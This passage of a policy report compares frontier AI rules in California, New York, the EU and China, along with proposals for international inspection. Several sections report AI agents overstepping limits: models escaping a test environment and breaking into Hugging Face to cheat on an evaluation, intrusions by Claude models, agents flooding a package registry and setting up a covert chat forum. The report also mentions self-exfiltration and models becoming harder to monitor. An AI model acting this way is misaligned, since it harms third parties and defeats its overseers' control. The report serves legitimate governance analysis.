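- A $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to fix a violation.

The first complaint has some merit, and the experts had also warned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. But in 2024 the Chamber had attacked SB 1047 as a threat to small startups, and legislators could hardly satisfy both objections. The final text addresses much of the complaint about deadlines, because an initial report needs only a short statement and the developer can amend it later. The $1 million penalty is a maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

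Other groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright, but after it passed, Meta called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement.

Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed New York's RAISE Act, and Jack Clark of Anthropic criticized the version that legislators passed. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support after Hochul aligned the act with California's law. Their support for the revised act suggests that they could accept disclosure and had objected mainly to the release ban, the penalties or the differences between the two states' laws.

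### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against the legislation, while other accounts say it took no public stance. The best evidence is an August 11, 2025 letter to Newsom from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), does not mention SB 53 or ask for a veto. The Assembly committee's list of registered supporters and opponents doesn't include OpenAI either.

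But Lehane did ask California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it was already working with CAISI, so it would have qualified almost immediately. Wiener's office said that companies disclose their safety plans privately to officials under the EU's rules. The CAISI agreement covered tests of capabilities relevant to national security. Neither the code nor the agreement would have given Californians the public documents that SB 53 requires.

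OpenAI therefore did not formally oppose SB 53, but it sought an exemption that would have left the law with little effect on the company. Transformer reported that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, suspected OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Legislators included a much narrower version of Lehane's idea. California may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A company that chooses this route and breaks the federal rule also breaks state law.

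### The patchwork argument

OpenAI's main argument in 2025 was that companies would have to follow different rules in each state. In a post about Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" from about 1,000 bills then before state legislatures. That number is about right for AI bills of every kind, but few of them concerned catastrophic risks from frontier models. Of the ten AI laws New York enacted in 2025, only the RAISE Act dealt with the safety of frontier models. Others covered subjects such as companion chatbots, synthetic performers in advertising and rent-setting software.

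California's and New York's laws are also nearly identical, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and almost the same list of subjects for a framework. A developer could publish one framework for both states and report every incident within 72 hours, though it would still need to file separate reports. New York's new office could also make the two states' rules diverge. The patchwork argument is mostly about what other states might do later. It was stronger against the version of the RAISE Act that legislators first passed, which conflicted with California's approach.

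### Incidents that nobody has to report

Supporters of oversight complained instead that the definition of an incident was too narrow. SB 53 limited several categories of incident to events that cause actual harm, and Hochul's amendments brought the same definition to New York. The earlier New York text would have required developers to report stolen weights or a model acting without a user's request if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would make any theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over the model reportable, even if nobody was injured.

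In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. No death, injury or billion-dollar loss is known to have followed, so on the plain wording of SB 53 OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if the models had used deception against the company and clearly increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about both conditions. The FRONTIER Act's definition would almost certainly cover the escape as a loss of control.

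A wider definition would also have drawbacks. If companies had to report every unrequested action by a model, officials might receive thousands of trivial reports, and companies would have a reason not to look closely for such actions. But if the state receives reports mainly after people have died, it has few chances to learn from near misses.

### Compelled disclosure as compelled speech

Companies can also challenge disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about its own product. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law made X express opinions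 on contested subjects.

The main AI case concerns another California law, which requires developers to publish documentation about the data used to train their systems. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in late December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and would destroy the value of its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

Some of what SB 53 requires companies to publish, such as a model's release date and supported languages, is plain fact. A published assessment of catastrophic risk is easier to challenge because experts disagree about how likely such risks are. It helps the law that each company chooses its own thresholds and methods, and that the ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. Confidential incident reports look even safer from challenge because they resemble filings that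 many regulated businesses already make. If courts accepted the speech argument, the published framework would be most at risk, even though companies accept it more readily than the law's other measures.

### Washington against the states

The federal government also resisted state oversight. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The moratorium went far beyond frontier safety and would have covered rules on subjects such as deepfakes and automated hiring. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported a moratorium, while Anthropic opposed it. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also objected, partly to protect their own laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Supporters tried again in that year's defense bill and failed.

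President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11 that directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order created a litigation task force in the Justice Department and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. The only law it named was a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, but it also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information. That description could fit both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the law firm DWT thought the two laws could be "prime targets".

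An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, including those that regulate AI development, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul signed the final amendments the same month. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks could help it survive a claim that it interferes with interstate commerce.

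### SB 53 in force

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. There is no public count of the incidents companies have reported. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts reports from developers and the public but gives no count. The state's first anonymized summary and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports are due in 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. California does not require a public count of investigations or penalties. Individual reports are confidential, so outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in unless the company or the state tells them.

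Published frameworks have been easier to use. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before 2026 such a dispute would have been about a voluntary promise rather than a possible violation of state law. But an outside group can only argue from what the company publishes, while an auditor could have looked at the internal records.

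In August 2026, a year after Lehane's letter, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards throughout development. The request came a month after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said that its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

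Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. Stigler's theory would predict the request, because OpenAI had already paid for safeguards that its competitors might still have to buy. In 2025, Lehane had used the same point about costs to argue that smaller companies should be exempt. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and it had just seen what its models could do before release. Even so, it did not ask California to restore the outside audits, and the duties it proposed would leave the company monitoring itself.

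## European Union rules for general-purpose models, 2023 to 2026

The European Union had a binding law on general-purpose AI before California and New York passed their disclosure laws. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. As of July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In late 2023, the EU's three biggest countries tried to keep such binding duties out of the Act.

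### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the Act in 2021 for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that products like it are built on. Negotiators were working on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for more powerful models, when France, Germany and Italy rejected it in November 2023. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, calls this a U-turn and attributes it to pressure from the countries' own AI companies.

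France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Although described as mandatory, the codes would have bound only the companies that signed them, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

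Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two of Europe's leading developers of general-purpose models, lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products, as ordinary safety law does, and not the models inside them. He was right that risk depends partly on use, since the same model can write poems or rank job applicants. But a company that builds on another developer's model usually can't see how the developer trained it and has little chance of removing a dangerous ability.

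This dispute fits Stigler's theory in one respect, because challengers fought rules that richer competitors could more easily afford to follow. But the market leaders OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft also lobbied against the same part of the Act, mostly out of public view. In May 2023, about a week after asking the Senate for licensing, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply, though he soon took this back. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. Some members of the European Parliament asked whether the campaign to protect European companies had also served an American one, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying.

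### Systemic risk without a license

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties for models but reserved the heaviest for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add other models to this group. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations as the Act's threshold.

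Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, "without undue delay";
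- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

A developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, but it does not need a license or the Commission's approval to release the model. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act kept the three governments' idea of a code but gave it a smaller role. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, but the Act binds them whether or not they sign the code.

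### What the Code of Practice requires

Independent experts appointed by the Commission finished the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay", which start when a developer learns that its model was involved.

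| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

California allows 15 days for most incidents. Under the European rules, a company must also report when a link between its model and a harm is reasonably likely, so it can't wait for proof. It must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template repeats that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

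The Code also requires independent outside experts to evaluate a model, which neither California nor New York requires. A developer can skip this if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

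The exemption for similarly safe models should mostly apply to minor updates and cheaper versions, since a company's new flagship is usually more capable than anything it has tested before. The exemption for failed searches could matter more, because few organizations can test frontier models well, and a developer that offered poor terms or too little time might find none willing to do it.

Developers send two main documents to the AI Office. The first is their safety framework, due within five business days of its adoption. The second is a "Model Report" on each model, which describes the risks the developer found, the safeguards it applied and the results of outside evaluations. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the duty to submit this report before release one of the Code's most notable, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the full report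 up to 15 business days later. The AI Office receives both documents essentially unredacted, while the public may get only summaries. European officials therefore learn much more about a model than California's do.

### What changed between drafts

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final text. Some duties shrank along the way.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final Code |
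|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research (November 2024) | Four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Performance indicators | Included, then dropped by March 2025 | None |
| Outside scrutiny | A separate commitment covering risk assessment in general, with exemptions (March 2025) | A requirement in an appendix, covering model evaluations, with exemptions |
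| Incident reporting | A separate commitment (March 2025) | A separate commitment with deadlines |
| Report on each model to the AI Office | Required (March 2025) | Required |

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. The experts merged several commitments, so the drop in number makes the change look larger than it was. In the third draft, they also announced that they had dropped the performance indicators and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

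Companies lobbied hard during the drafting. In February 2025 Google's Kent Walker criticized the draft's provisions on copyright and outside testing, and Meta's Joel Kaplan said his company would not sign it as it stood. The narrower duty on outside scrutiny is consistent with these complaints, but civil society groups and governments also commented, and no public record links specific edits to requests. Incident reporting met much less opposition and stayed in the Code, perhaps because it left so much undecided. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* noted in 2025 that the final Code did not settle the criteria for reporting a serious incident.

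### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). By signing, Mistral accepted detailed safety duties less than two years after fighting rules for foundation models. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

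Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, which includes outside testing and incident reports, and refused the chapters on documentation and copyright. The company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. This is some evidence that safety testing was not the main obstacle, at least for a company that also faced questions about its training data.

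Meta refused to sign any part of the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He named no clause, so it's unclear whether Meta objected to the safety chapter. Meta must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and warned that companies that haven't signed may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

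### Objections from Washington

US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft Code. Soares reports that in July 2026, after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

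The Google fine came under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and much of Washington's anger has concerned that law and Europe's rules for online platforms. That anger is therefore weak evidence that the US government objects to requirements such as incident reporting. The threats could still make the Commission more reluctant to fine an American AI company. Before the Commission's new powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve".

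Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has replied that the United States is arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). In November the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped the midterm elections, which had weakened Trump, would make a global agreement easier (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

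### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

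In July 2025 dozens of chief executives of European companies, including Mensch, called for a two-year pause that would have included the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but later proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule. The frontier duties were probably easier to retain because only a few companies, most of them American, build models with systemic risk, while the postponed rules affect many European businesses.

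The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, received questions about safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission enclosed guidance on conducting an outside evaluation.

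If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Developers in the United States have granted such access by agreement, but in Europe they risk a fine if they refuse. There is no public sign that the office has used this power yet. In early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic.

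Officials are also clarifying what the Code left vague about outside evaluators. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence from the developer, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Such scores could stop a company from choosing a friendly evaluator. But if few organizations scored well, more companies could claim they had found no qualified evaluator.

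The office plans a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, a more intrusive form of oversight. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes them as having access like an employee's to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. It asks what they should be allowed to publish and when a developer could redact their findings. These questions remain open, and the Code does not require embedded evaluators.

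### What counts as a serious incident

OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic told it about three intrusions by Claude models. Commission officials said both companies had briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai. Both accounts could be true if the Commission kept what it knew from legislators.

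It is less clear whether the law required OpenAI to report. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch examines the question in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026). Legislators wrote the Act's only definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems, before they added the duties on models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and nobody was hurt, which leaves harm to property. If "property" means physical objects, as it seems to in this context, a company whose AI agents break into another company's servers might not have to report it.

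The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model as serious incidents, and the Code's five-day deadline applies to them. Neither document binds the courts. Herbosch thinks judges should accept the wider reading anyway, because the duty is meant to inform regulators of systemic risks and the narrow reading would defeat that purpose. He also points out that the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself to an outside system, so a model can evidently be the attacker as well as the target.

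Another difficulty is that the Act mainly applies to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was primarily responsible for the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 during the incident, also took part. Herbosch argues that its involvement brought the whole incident under the Act. The Act might not cover an attack by internal models alone, even if the victims were European.

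OpenAI's other incidents suggest that the definition matters in practice. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and independent security researchers later disclosed the episode. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not reported it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The company said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. That is plausible, though OpenAI could also have thought these two cases too minor to report under any interpretation.

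Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A wider definition would not help with incidents that a developer has failed to notice. Herbosch proposes that the AI Office clarify whether near misses count, and that it be more lenient with companies that report everything, much as aviation regulators protect pilots who report their mistakes.

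On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The companies could cite the Act's research exemption. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research, an approach that would not depend on the definition of a serious incident.

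## China's pre-release filing and proposals for international inspection

China regulates public AI services more strictly than the EU, which lets a developer release a model first and answer officials' questions later. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China has had to test it, send the results to the country's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC), and wait for officials to accept the filing.

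### How a filing works

The CAC and six other agencies created this duty in their *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot. The process usually runs like this:

1. The company tests its own service and writes a security assessment.
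2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office with its user agreement, its rules for labeling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents, question the model through a test account, and pass the file to the CAC in Beijing for another review.
4. The CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

A Chinese standards committee set the pass marks in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on a sample of 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse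 at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political. Staff also check at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable.

These are mostly tests of what a chatbot says. The 2024 document mentions models that deceive people or help make biological weapons as long-term risks to watch, but sets no pass mark for either.

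By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Another 159 products using models already on the list had completed a lighter registration with provincial offices.

The Measures set no deadline for a decision. Chinese advisers who prepare filings commonly tell clients to allow three to six months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the public 168 days later, though the rules were not final for most of that time. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time, for reasons that weren't very clear, and passed the second time, after months.

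### Is it licensing?

China's pre-release filing works as a license for public chatbots, although it isn't formally one. The Chinese term, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and under China's Administrative Licensing Law a ministry-level rule like the Interim Measures can't create a license. But a company can't lawfully open a covered service until officials accept its filing, and they can delay the launch by not issuing a filing number.

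However, the approval covers a service, not the model behind it. The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. The Measures also don't clearly cover publishing a model's weights for download. The Chinese system doesn't address theft before release or internal use, both of which Anderljung and colleagues had raised as concerns in 2023.

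China's experience is evidence against the claim that requiring approval before release must cripple an industry, since Chinese companies filed hundreds of services and took the lead in open models. It is weaker evidence about the effects of licensing for catastrophic risk, because a company can fix a failed political answer with a keyword filter, but nobody has a comparably quick fix for a model that deceives its testers.

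Official discretion is a bigger worry. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the CAC was holding up AI services Apple had developed with Alibaba, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States. If that is right, officials were using a content rule as leverage in the dispute. Companies elsewhere fear that a licensing office would use its powers in the same way.

### What Chinese companies won, and what they could say

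In April 2023, the CAC published a draft that was much stricter than the final text, which came out three months later. Chinese legal scholars openly criticized the draft, and companies could comment on it.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Security assessment | Every service open to the public | Services that can influence opinion or mobilize people |
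| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Provider guarantees that it is true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve it |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months | Act promptly; retraining is one option |
| Users' real identities | Provider must collect them | Dropped |
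| Fines specific to these rules | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | Dropped |

Several of the changes removed duties that no developer could have met, such as guaranteeing that all text scraped from the internet is true. The approval step survived, so the pattern resembles what Culpepper found in takeover law, with business winning on the details while there was little public debate.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the companies. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the agencies that joined it in issuing the final text included the ministries responsible for industry and science. Those ministries want Chinese AI to grow and may have asked for the same changes themselves.

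Chinese companies may object to the filing system without opposing it openly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later officials halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he had also founded, which would have been the largest in history, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. An executive who remembers this won't write a letter like the one Andreessen Horowitz sent about SB 1047. Researchers can find resistance in California by reading letters, lawsuits and testimony, but in China they would find almost none this way, whether or not it existed. Changes between drafts of the rules are better evidence, as are products that companies sell only to businesses to stay outside the rules, but neither shows how strongly anyone objected.

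### When states are the ones inspected

Governments that oversee companies at home may have to accept oversight themselves if they want to know what rivals are building. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why they rarely do. Two rivals that both arm often end up in about the same position as if neither had, but with less money, so they should be able to reach a deal. Coe and Vaynman think monitoring is the main obstacle. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but the more they reveal, the more a rival learns about the state's weaknesses. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough inspection to catch cheating.

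They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War. These three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, UN inspectors looking for banned weapons had to enter sites that belonged to Saddam Hussein's security services, and US intelligence used the inspections to learn about his regime.

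AI could make the trade-off worse. An inspector who learns how a developer trained its best model can pass the method on, a risk that doesn't arise when inspectors count missiles.

Proposals for an AI inspectorate mostly borrow from nuclear energy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would begin with model evaluations by national safety institutes, then agree on safeguards, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centers. A second agreement would require every advanced chip to be identified and registered, with random audits. Countries could not import these chips unless the agency had certified their domestic rules. Belfield thinks the supply chain makes this feasible, because many of the steps in making AI chips can be done by only one to three companies, whereas each item on the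 nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the threat of losing imports would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and its effect on China would weaken as China made more of its own.

Chip monitoring is attractive because it might prove something without revealing much. In one scheme that Belfield cites, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Coe and Vaynman's question can be put to each kind of check:

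| Check | What it would prove | What it would miss | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use of a data center | A large site is running | Whether it is training AI or, say, modeling the climate | Size and location, often visible by satellite anyway |
| Challenges to random chips | Whether chips are free or busy | What the busy ones are doing | How heavily the site is used |
| Meter built into the chip | How many operations it has performed | What the model can do | The scale of training runs |
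| Tests of the model itself | Some of what it can do | Models that nobody declared | Strengths, and perhaps ways around safeguards |

The checks that reveal the least information also provide the weakest evidence of compliance. The first three might be enough for an agreement to report large training runs, but an agreement not to build models with certain dangerous abilities would need the fourth.

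The hardware isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, and software can recognize AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training. Chip-level meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which means between late 2031 and 2034, counting from the paper's publication. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated and harder to control.

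Ansari argues that monitoring hardware has to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but doesn't have to prevent it. Such hardware would be easier to build, but a state might still not trust a rival's device inside its own data centers. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip the company sold to China. Nvidia denied that there were any.

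### Where governments stood in late 2026

On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the call had 22 endorsers two days later, not including the United States, China, Britain or France. The call is not binding and creates no agency.

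President Trump, whose administration had already objected to Europe's rules, told the UN General Assembly the next day that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). Among American developers, by contrast, Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council on September 23 that states should have systems to evaluate and verify frontier AI, and Sam Altman asked for rapid incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

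China's stated position is more favorable to international governance. Xi Jinping said in July that no single country should dominate AI, and in Washington in September that AI development must always remain under human control, as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organization in 2025, but neither that proposal nor Xi's statements commit it to letting foreigners into its data centers.

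The Paris Call of November 9 went furthest in getting companies and governments to sign the same text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out its promises:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
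- They will put results that aren't sensitive in a public repository, in a standard format.
- Developers will make it easier for qualified independent experts to test their models, and will have a way to shut the models down.
- Signatories will strengthen early warnings and notices of serious incidents, and will study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the international declaration on AI safety and security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting. Britain and Japan also took part, and accounts differ on whether Japan endorsed the text. The French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews'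 *International security of the AI* (2026)). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

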